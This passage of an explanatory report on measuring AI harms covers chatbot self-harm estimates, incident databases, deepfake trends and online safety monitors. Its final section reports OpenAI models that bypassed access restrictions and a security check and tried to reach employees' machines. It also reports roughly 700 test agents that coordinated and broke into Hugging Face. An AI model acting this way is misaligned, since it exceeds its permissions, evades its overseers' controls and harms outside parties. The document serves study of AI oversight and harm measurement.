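In the first column, this is (0.634% − 0.5%) / 0.895, which gives back 0.15%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. With the same flags, an assumed specificity of 99.4% gives a share of 0.04%, and 99.6% gives 0.26%. To know the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the team would need human verdicts on about 19,000 users who are not at risk, and the share could still be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.26%.

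Reviewing flagged and unflagged users separately gives a much narrower range for the share of users at risk, with fewer reviews. If specialists check 1,000 randomly chosen flags and find that 21% are correct, about 0.135% of all users are both flagged and at risk, give or take 0.016 percentage points. If they then check 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users and find no missed cases, the rule of three from the robotaxi section gives an upper limit on missed cases of 0.03% of users. The true share at risk is then probably between about 0.12% and 0.18%.

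Human verdicts contain errors too. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether the chatbot's replies were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They might agree more or less often about which users are at risk. But if specialists wrongly marked one in 1,000 of the other users as at risk, they would add about 0.1 percentage points to a true at-risk share of 0.15%.

### The four-part monitoring question

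An estimate of the number of at-risk users provides the exposure for a harm rate. To turn such estimates into a trend, Mengesha and colleagues start with the same four-part question as in the pharmacy example. For chatbots, the subject is conversations between US users and conversational AI systems. The opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is the system encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and the timeframe is each calendar year.

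Asking instead about teenagers, or about companion apps that play a character, would require different data, which could show a different trend. The wording of the question also defines harm, in this case as a bad response, whether or not the user was hurt.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
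| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Mandatory crash filings |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | User counts multiplied by a published share |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | A panel's bounds on unreported fraud |
| 4 | Abstain | No estimate |

The analyst abstains if the experts cannot agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Mengesha and colleagues count abstention as a finding because it identifies a harm for which better data are needed. They declined to classify the trend in wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors because they found only a handful of documented cases a year and no reliable count of searches by state and local police.

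If both quantities can be estimated, their directions determine the category.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |
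| Unclassifiable | Either direction unclear | Either direction unclear | Collect better data |

The categories leave out total harm, which can grow even when the trend is Mitigating, as it did at the pharmacy chain. Mengesha and colleagues therefore advise reading a category alongside the underlying totals.

### Reworking the self-harm estimate

Incident databases were little help with the chatbot question because the news reports they rely on cover dramatic events more than private conversations. The AI Incident Database, which collects mainly press reports, held two matching cases from 2024 and 12 from 2025. An AI system estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Two entries accounted for almost all of the increase in harms, and one of them reported OpenAI's own statement about users with suicidal thoughts. The database could not be used to check the company's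 estimate independently because it was partly recording that estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore combined partial sources. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were in the United States. They used shares of web traffic to scale this number up to include other companies' chatbots. They then applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every company in every week of both years, counting one conversation per at-risk user per week.

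They also needed the share of conversations with a harmful response. From OpenAI's published test results, they derived rates of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The rate fell when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August, and again when OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly US chatbot users (recalculated) | 51 million | 153 million | 3.0 |
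| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |

A month-by-month recalculation reproduces these totals but also shows a reversal that the yearly comparison hides. On these inputs, monthly harmful responses rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to 615,000 in July 2025, then fell to 125,000 in December 2025, although use had grown sevenfold over the two years. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period.

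They classify the trend as Mitigating with a weight of 58.6%, which is not the probability that chatbots became safer. To calculate the weight, they first give each total a 95% confidence range, judging that the harm totals could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure totals by a factor of 1.5. A simulation then repeatedly draws all four totals at random and classifies each draw. In a recalculation from the published inputs, about 82.3% of draws are Mitigating, 13.5% are Escalating, and the rest change by less than about 5%, which the method treats as flat and therefore unclassifiable.

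The method then reduces the weights when the draws disagree about a trend's direction. Exposure rises in almost every draw, so only the trend in harm per exposure matters. Subtracting 13.5% from 82.3% leaves 68.8%, which Mitigating and Escalating share in proportion to their draws. Mitigating receives about 59%, Escalating about 10%, and Unclassifiable the remaining 31%. The published weights are almost the same, at 58.6%, 9.8% and 31.6%.

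In the same simulation, total harm rises in about 85% of draws. In most draws, it rises even though harm per conversation falls.

The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues derived one from the other. If the true share of at-risk users were 0.3% instead of 0.15% in both years, harm and exposure would both double, and harm per conversation would stay the same. The estimated improvement therefore depends almost entirely on the three failure rates of 60%, 20% and 8%, which are the weakest inputs.

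### Failure rates from difficult tests

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that some of the tests were built around cases its models were already handling poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A 60% failure rate on these tests is therefore not evidence that 60% of ordinary conversations about suicide went badly in 2024. If the true rates in both years were a tenth of the test rates, there would have been 240,000 harmful responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025.

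That error would not change the trend, because the same factor of ten applies to both years. Mengesha and colleagues rely on errors cancelling in this way. But the errors cancel only if an update reduces failures by the same proportion in easy and hard conversations, and the companies' own results suggest that it does not.

| Model change | Test | Failures before | Failures after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
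| GPT-5, August to October 2025 | Over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| GPT-5, August to October 2025 | Messages expressing intent to self-harm | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5, August to October 2025 | Requests for self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | Single messages with clear risk | 2.8% | 1.4% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | Longer conversations | 44% | 14% | 68% |
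| Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | Real conversations in which an older model had already replied | 64% | 9% | 86% |

Anthropic's newer model failed between half and six-sevenths less often than the older one, depending on the test. The last test was the hardest for the older model because the model had to continue a conversation that might already have become concerning. Applying that test's result to all conversations would greatly overstate the improvement if most of them resembled the single messages used in testing.

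One part of the chatbot estimate has some support from real use. OpenAI estimated that the rate of responses falling short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm fell by 65% after the August version of GPT-5, close to the 60% fall (from 20% to 8%) that Mengesha and colleagues assumed. But OpenAI published no such figure for the earlier change from GPT-4o to GPT-5, where Mengesha and colleagues assumed the largest drop, from 60% to 20%. Clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October version on difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers, while the assumed rates imply 87% fewer.

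The other doubtful assumption is that every company's chatbot improved when ChatGPT did. By late 2025, other companies had more than a third of the traffic. They included makers of companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and often designed to agree with users. The next table keeps the original exposure estimates and shows how the result changes under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption for August to December 2025 | Harmful responses in 2025 | Fall in harm per conversation |
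|---|---|---|
| As published | 4 million | 45% |
| Failures fall by 52% from GPT-4o's rate, as in the clinicians' comparison | 5 million | 29% |
| Published rates for ChatGPT, no improvement elsewhere | 5 million | 29% |
| Both changes | 5.8 million | 19% |

Harm per conversation falls in every row, so the direction is fairly robust as long as ChatGPT itself improved. The category is not robust, because either change alone lowers the weight on Mitigating from 59% to about a third and makes Unclassifiable the leading category at about 55%. Under the framework's rules, the safer conclusion is that the data do not yet support a classification.

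More recent tests also suggest improvement but do not give failure rates for ordinary use. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, but did not give the starting level. A rise from 60% to 90% would cut failures by three-quarters, while a rise from 40% to 60% would cut them by only a third. Digital Trends reports a later company figure of roughly 99% compliance in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

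In 2026, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce independently evaluated 77 model variants from several companies in over 50,000 simulated conversations. It found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes handled creative writing and roleplay about suicide poorly. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make its simulations more realistic. It also studied how the models that outsiders usually test differ from the apps that consumers use. The evaluation addresses weaknesses of earlier tests, including their reliance on a single company's results.

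An analyst estimating failures in ordinary use would also have to weight each kind of conversation by how often it occurs. Benchmarks rarely match those frequencies. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, emergencies make up 28.3% of the conversations in OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, and the benchmark's developers warn that its mix of topics does not reflect ChatGPT's real traffic. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found 332 mental health conversations among the 5,000 in HealthBench, an earlier benchmark. Only 4.5% of the 332, or about 15, concerned a suicidal crisis, so a model could fail all of those with little effect on its overall score.

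### Setting an alarm on a stream of outputs

To interrupt a dangerous conversation, a company needs an alarm that works while the chatbot is responding, because a yearly estimate comes too late. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple alarm in which a second model, the verifier, reads the output so far and scores how likely it is to be safe. The alarm goes off the first time the score falls below a threshold, and the company can then stop the response or pass it to a person.

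The difficulty is where to set the threshold. A high one catches more unsafe outputs but also interrupts more safe ones. In this setting a false alarm is an alarm on a safe output, not a mistaken signal that the whole system has deteriorated. The team chooses the highest false-alarm rate it will accept, ε, and collects *n* safe conversations that people have already labelled. It then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

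(false alarms in the sample + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may wrongly flag at most 49 of them, because (49 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 5%. The added 1 allows for the next, unseen conversation. To set the threshold, the team takes the lowest score from each conversation, sorts these scores, and uses the 50th from the bottom.

This rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over the samples the team might have drawn, but an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too high. A stricter version requires an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate to stay below 5%. With 95% confidence, it would allow only about 35 false alarms among the 999, but the lower threshold would miss more unsafe outputs.

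Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematical solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Both kept false alarms within the limit and raised alarms earlier than monitors based on e-processes. When a mathematical solution was faulty, their alarms came about halfway through it, but the e-process monitors caught more of the faulty solutions.

The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. A verifier trained to detect harmful text as it appears caught nearly all the unsafe outputs in one dataset. In another, a general-purpose safety model caught fewer than 80%. On the mathematical problems, the team also tried using the generating model's own confidence in its words, which requires no separate verifier. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this signal caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for a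 dedicated verifier.

None of these tests involved users at risk of suicide, and unsafe replies may be far rarer in those users' conversations. Suppose 0.15% of conversations contain an unsafe reply, and the monitor catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of safe conversations. Only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm merely displays a helpline, but not if it ends the conversation or alerts a relative. Limiting false alarms to 0.5% of safe conversations would raise the correct share to about 19% if the monitor still caught 80% of the unsafe ones. It would probably catch fewer, because meeting the stricter limit means flagging fewer conversations overall.

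The guarantee also assumes that the labelled conversations come from the same population as the ones being monitored. A new model, a new group of users or a new style of roleplay can break that assumption, and the team then has to label a fresh sample. The guarantee covers false alarms, so it would not prevent missed detections like those OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most*. Some harmful content had got through, usually because the company's classifier underestimated its severity, and OpenAI said it was adjusting its thresholds. Schirmer and colleagues describe a version that limits missed detections instead, but it needs labelled examples of unsafe outputs, which are much harder to collect.

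### Unsafe replies and harmed people

Even a perfect alarm for unsafe replies would not measure how many people were harmed. A novelist may come to no harm from a reply that breaks the rules, while someone else may die after a conversation in which every reply followed them, perhaps because the warning signs were spread over several weeks. OpenAI acknowledges that a request can look harmless until it is read alongside earlier conversations, and it has begun keeping short safety summaries to connect them.

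To measure the harm a chatbot causes, an overseer would need to know what happened to its users and what would have happened without it. Among more than a million people a week with signs of suicidal planning, some would die whatever the chatbot replied, and others may be alive partly because of a good reply. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis must subtract the harm that AI systems prevent, but they do not try to do this in their estimate of 4 million harmful responses.

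Interventions complicate the comparison further, as treatment did for the hospital scores. Comparing flagged and unflagged users would not show the benefit of a helpline banner, because the flagged users were at higher risk to begin with.

Companies measure some things closer to an outcome. Anthropic found that people's messages typically became more positive during supportive conversations with its Claude models. This describes mood only within the conversation, and someone who sounds calmer in a chat can still be in danger afterward. The company also accepts reports from users and third parties about people at risk whom its automated systems missed, but this depends on someone else noticing the risk.

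In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that alerts a person chosen by the user when ChatGPT detects a serious safety risk. The feature could help show whether alerts lead to support from another person, because someone outside the conversation would know about the alert. But NPR found that ChatGPT did not mention the feature to a new user, and OpenAI described adoption as "good" but gave no numbers.

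For harms this private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies instead of incident reports. A company could ask users who agree to be contacted how they are a month later, and compare answers from before and after a change to the chatbot. Such a survey could measure distress and perhaps suicide attempts, but counting deaths would require linking users' accounts to death records, which raises privacy problems.

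## News-based incident databases tested against mandatory crash reports

Databases built from news reports are the broadest public record of AI harm. They include crashes, scams and lawsuits, but journalists rarely learn of private chatbot conversations. Most harms have no complete count to check these databases against. Self-driving car collisions in California are an exception, because companies must report them to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, an April 2026 preprint by Sophia Abraham and colleagues, uses those filings to test whether a news-based database can show how AI risks change over time.

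### How two databases collect reports

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, 84% of which came from 123 named people. Most contributors send in articles they come across, so the record depends partly on what a small group reads.

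Editors of the AI Incident Database file all reports of one event under a single incident. The database's guide lists three checks for them: that the event is specific, that it would not have happened without the AI system, and that they have not mistaken a later article or lawsuit for a new event. Reports of risks that have not yet caused an event go into a separate list of "issues", as McGregor, Paeth and Lam explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). The editors add rules as new kinds of cases arrive. The earliest entries came from Google searches, for which compilers read promising links from the first three pages of results. A trend over the whole period therefore reflects both changes in harm and changes in how people looked for it.

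The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated alternative. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. A language model then sorts the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents in the monitor, over six times as many as in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a different method for entries before November 2024, so a change in the counts around that date may not reflect a change in harm.

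Duplicates inflate the monitor's total. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, but coverage of one death can continue for months as families sue and journalists write longer pieces. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbot conversations about self-harm, they found 8 matching entries from 2024 and 77 from 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

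Some entries do not describe a harmful event. OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test run by researchers. In June 2026, the OECD monitor labelled a retinal implant an "AI incident" although it had partly restored patients' sight. These examples don't give an error rate, but they show why analysts should read the entries before counting them.

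### Which harms reach the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the harms that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

News-based incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people with the means to complain, especially when AI is plainly responsible. A fatal robotaxi crash would almost certainly appear, but a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably would not, because no single applicant can see the pattern and no journalist reports it.

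Because so much harm goes unreported, Mengesha and colleagues regard even a database with duplicates as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. But a lower bound can rise while the harm falls. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can likewise fall while the number of reports on that theme grows. For example, if a theme goes from 50 of 100 reports to 80 of 400, its share falls from 50% to 20%.

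### From monthly counts to six phases

Public health officials face similar problems when they judge the stage of an epidemic from incomplete case counts. Abraham and colleagues adapt these officials' methods to separate risk from other factors that affect incident counts, such as growing use and changing press attention.

They first correct for late reports by dividing each recent month's count by the share of a month's incidents that the database has usually recorded by that point. If that share is 60%, three recorded incidents become five. Public health researchers call this nowcasting. Sean McGregor, a co-author who also directs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, told a NIST workshop that nowcasting was "possible! But also super hard" (McGregor, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

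The correction cannot change the count for a month with no recorded incidents, since zero divided by any share is still zero. It also covers only the latest six months, which may be too short. If the published delay parameters for self-driving cars are in days, half of the incidents enter the record within about 17 days, but 18% take more than six months.

The next adjustment divides incidents by exposure, such as miles driven. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, Abraham and colleagues also adjust for media attention. They measure attention by the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" and use a regression to estimate how many incidents to expect at that level of attention and exposure. The "excess risk" is the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected incidents. Adjusting for attention can remove real harm along with publicity, because a damaging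 deepfake also makes people search for the word.

An algorithm then looks for change points, the dates when the average shifts. It divides the series into segments, sums the squared distances of the values from their segment's average, and adds a penalty for every extra segment. For the monthly values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, a single segment has a total squared distance of 6, while two segments reduce it to 0. The algorithm keeps the break if the penalty is below 6. A lower penalty produces more breaks.

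Finally, fixed rules assign a phase based on the level of incidents and their recent trend. The last column shows the result for 75 self-driving incidents over the 128 months to February 2025.

| Phase | Rule | Months |
|---|---|---|
| No Evidenced Occurrence | No incidents | 73 |
| Rare Occurrence | Low level, rising | 0 |
| Rapid Expansion | Any level, rising | 16 |
| Endemic Unmitigated | High level, not rising | 13 |
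| Endemic Mitigated | Medium level, not rising | 26 |
| Rare Mitigated | Low level, not rising | 0 |

The word "mitigated" in these labels is misleading, because the labels can apply even if no one introduced a safeguard. The rules are also too sensitive for such small counts. "Rising" means a slope above 0.05 over three months, and going from no incidents to one gives a slope of 0.5.

The boundary between the two endemic phases matters even more. The preprint sets it at 0.3 standard deviations above the average, but in its sensitivity analysis, any boundary below 0.5 puts 30% of months in Endemic Unmitigated. The published figure is 10%, which matches a boundary of 0.5 or higher. The 26 months that account for the difference are probably those with exactly one incident, which is about 0.44 standard deviations above the average. The preprint's finding that self-driving cars spent little time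 in the worst phase therefore depends on how the rules classify months with only one incident in the news.

### The comparison with California's filings

Abraham and colleagues compared the database with the DMV filings from January 2019 to February 2025. They count this period as 85 months, but it spans only 74. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

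The two records moved in opposite directions after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023. Cruise's collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the news-based record, the average level of self-driving incidents rose over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage.

They then assigned phases to each record separately. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, or 13 of 85. Some matches would occur even between unrelated records. If one record puts 20% of months in a phase and the other puts 30% there, they will coincide on that phase in about 6% of months by chance. Adding up these products over all phases gives an expected agreement of 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

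kappa = (15.3% − 9.7%) / (100% − 9.7%) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Unweighted kappa treats every mismatch as equally serious. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares AI-made severity ratings with human ones using a weighted kappa, which counts confusing 1 with 4 more heavily than confusing 2 with 3.

The database and the DMV record could agree on the phase in at most 39 of the 85 months, which limits kappa to about 0.40. In the other 46 months the database had no incidents, so its phase had to be No Evidenced Occurrence, and the DMV record was never in that phase. Even in the 39 months where agreement was possible, the two agreed only a third of the time.

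Small counts also limit the correlation. If California averaged 9 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists covered a random 7% of them, the news would be an unbiased sample, but its correlation with the filings would be only about 0.4. The observed correlation is 0.123, so small counts probably do not explain all of the mismatch.

The records also cover different events. The 75 incidents come from several jurisdictions. Of the three rated most severe, one concerned Waze's navigation during a wildfire and another concerned allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance features. Neither was a self-driving car collision. The AI classifier that helped sort the database's incidents by topic still misclassifies some, according to the AI Incident Database. The comparison therefore shows that these news incidents are a poor guide to California collisions,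 but not how much of the problem comes from journalists' choices.

For the 48 months with mileage data, Abraham and colleagues also calculated incidents per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, and they suggest that increased driving explains the incident counts better than increased danger does. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The 95% interval, recalculated from these figures, runs from a fall of about 0.065 a month to a rise of about 0.02, so the data are compatible with cars becoming safer or more dangerous. The mileage also comes from reports on testing and may omit commercial service.

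### Deepfakes and the March 2022 break

Deepfakes have no equivalent of the DMV filings. Abraham and colleagues applied their method to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and found a lasting rise in excess risk from March 2022. They describe this as a move from a dormant phase to an endemic one, with no recovery in the following 43 months. The first three rows below show that analysis, and the last three show the results for the later years under a lower penalty, which allows more breaks.

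| Analysis | Period | Incidents a month | Excess risk (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three segments | March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Three segments | July 2020 to February 2022 | 0.3 | −0.83 |
| Three segments | March 2022 to September 2025 | 6.5 | +0.43 |
| Five segments | October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| Five segments | January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
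| Five segments | February to September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

Deepfake incidents clearly became more common in the database, but the evidence for a permanent change in March 2022 is weaker. Excess risk rose by 1.26 standard deviations then, but 0.78 of that rise only returned it to its level before July 2020. With five segments, the main rise comes in January 2023, and excess risk returns almost to average in 2025. A robustness check that apparently uses the same settings as the main analysis puts the break in September 2021. Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but elsewhere they credit Roop with a "viral explosion" in 2023.

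"Excess risk" is also a confusing name for this measure. The regression includes a smooth curve over time, so a steady worsening becomes part of the expected count. The "excess" is each month's departure from that curve, which does not show how dangerous deepfakes are.

The exposure measure is the weakest part of the analysis. Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the stars that eight deepfake tools received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark, so someone can star a tool and never run it. People can also make thousands of deepfakes with a commercial app that has no GitHub page. The researchers halved the weight of stars every 24 months to allow for outdated tools, but they chose the eight tools from those most popular in December 2025, so they may have left out earlier tools that people used and abandoned.

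They also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so measured exposure can never grow more than tenfold. Between the first and last rows of the table, incidents per month rose 66-fold. Incidents per unit of exposure therefore rose 6.6-fold if exposure grew tenfold, but fell by two-thirds if actual use grew 200-fold. Without a better measure of use, the data cannot show which happened. Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the preprint, later classified the trend in deepfake scams as Unclassifiable.

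In the preprint, Abraham and colleagues also tested whether 22 policies and other events changed the risk. Excess risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 (p = 0.002), which they take as evidence that platforms can reduce deepfake harm. But they compared the three months before the change with the three months after. The database recorded 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so all six months together would contain one or two incidents.

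### Expert readings of the same record

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts should declare the phase, using statistics as one input, because the automatic phases matched the filings poorly. Experts can use facts missing from a monthly count. They can set aside Tesla incidents because a human was supervising the car, or notice from the location of a crash that a company has entered a new city. They also know who could act on a warning. A regulator can contact the few companies that run robotaxi fleets, but nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of anonymous people have copied.

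As a demonstration, the researchers read the self-driving incidents and picked three events: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and Cruise's exit after October 2023. They report that this reading identified two of the most important change points in the DMV filings. The nearest change points were in December 2021, six months before Cruise's arrival, and August 2023, two months before the October 2023 date used for its exit.

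That is weak evidence for expert judgement. The DMV record had five change points in just over six years, so about three-quarters of all months lie within six months of one. Two dates picked at random would both fall that close to a change point more than half the time. The automatic method also found two of the five, in February 2021 and November 2024, and got the month right for both. The expert reading still added something by picking up different changes, including the one around Cruise's suspension.

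Abraham and colleagues also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in driving. Waymo's school-bus fault, which came with a software update, shows how that assumption can fail. They acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. An overseer would need different evidence to tell whether a new release is more dangerous.

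No independent panel took part in the test. The researchers say they deliberately left out companies' safety reports, but they had already analysed the DMV filings when they presented their reading, and those filings may have influenced it. They nevertheless claim in the April preprint that their case study shows an informed panel of experts can determine phases in a way that serves the public.

The later version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes a narrower claim. Its abstract replaces the panel with an "expert reading" that finds boundaries the statistics miss, and describes the framework's contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it". It also gives the kappa of 0.062, which the preprint's abstract left out. It still makes a strong claim about deepfakes, that there was a single important transition in March 2022 and no return to the earlier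 level.

To test the panel idea fairly, researchers could recruit several groups of experts who had not seen the filings. Each group would receive the news incidents in the order they became public and declare a phase before seeing the next month's reports. Researchers could then use kappa to compare each group's declarations with the filings, the automatic method and the other groups' declarations. If the groups disagreed, a phase declaration would depend heavily on who sat on the panel.

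## OpenAI's agents in 2026 and learning from single incidents

The news-based record of self-driving incidents is thin, but an expert can compare dozens of events. For some harms, there is only one known event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI called the break-in the first known attack by a group of AI agents acting without authorisation. Nobody could have estimated a rate for such attacks from past cases, and a single case adds little, but people can still learn from it how the harm came about.

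### The model that OpenAI paused and restored

OpenAI had already seen milder failures in a system its own staff were using. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring and saw unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

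In one example, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public benchmark. Its instructions were to post the result only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's rules specified a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then submitted the result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. OpenAI presents this incident among the lessons of internal use, although it happened in an internal evaluation.

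In another example, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve itself. A security check blocked the first attempt, but the model then worked around the check and told the user it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a control that checks one action at a time may allow a sequence that no person would have approved.

OpenAI made several changes before it restored access. Its staff turned the observed failures into new tests. They found that the model retained its instructions less well as runs grew longer, so they trained it to retain them. They also gave users a clearer view of long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described an earlier OpenAI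 system that reviewed internal coding agents after their sessions had ended. That system could find harm but could not interrupt it.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI re-ran "a small set" of the internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. In one miss, the model tried and failed to access other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI may have rated these two misses as low severity partly because both actions happened to fail.

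The re-runs are weak evidence. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases. If the safeguards had caught ten serious cases out of ten, the true catch rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. The cases probably overlapped with the failures that guided the safeguards' design, so they could not show how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI also notes that a re-run does not always reproduce the original behaviour, so some re-runs may not have tested the safeguards.

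OpenAI also cited the fact that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. It did not say how many sessions this covered, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate an upper limit on the harm rate. Suppose the model had caused two serious events per 1,000 sessions before the pause. Even if the changes had achieved nothing, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no serious events in the next 1,000 sessions. The evidence justified limited access that the company could pause again, but not a wide release.

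### Two intrusions that OpenAI found late

The long-horizon model was in internal use. The agents in the next two cases were being tested, and OpenAI had not deployed them to do this work for anyone.

| Case | Status of the agents | Date of the harm | OpenAI identified it | How the affected party learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | Internal use, plus one example from an evaluation | Before 20 July 2026 | During monitored use | Mostly internal |
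| Hugging Face | Under test | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Its own detection |
| Medicare portal | Under test | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | OpenAI's email of 10 September |

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber safeguards switched off for the test.

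According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live data-processing system and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion.

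OpenAI had received warnings before the intrusion at Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, took the affected software offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the intrusion began four days later.

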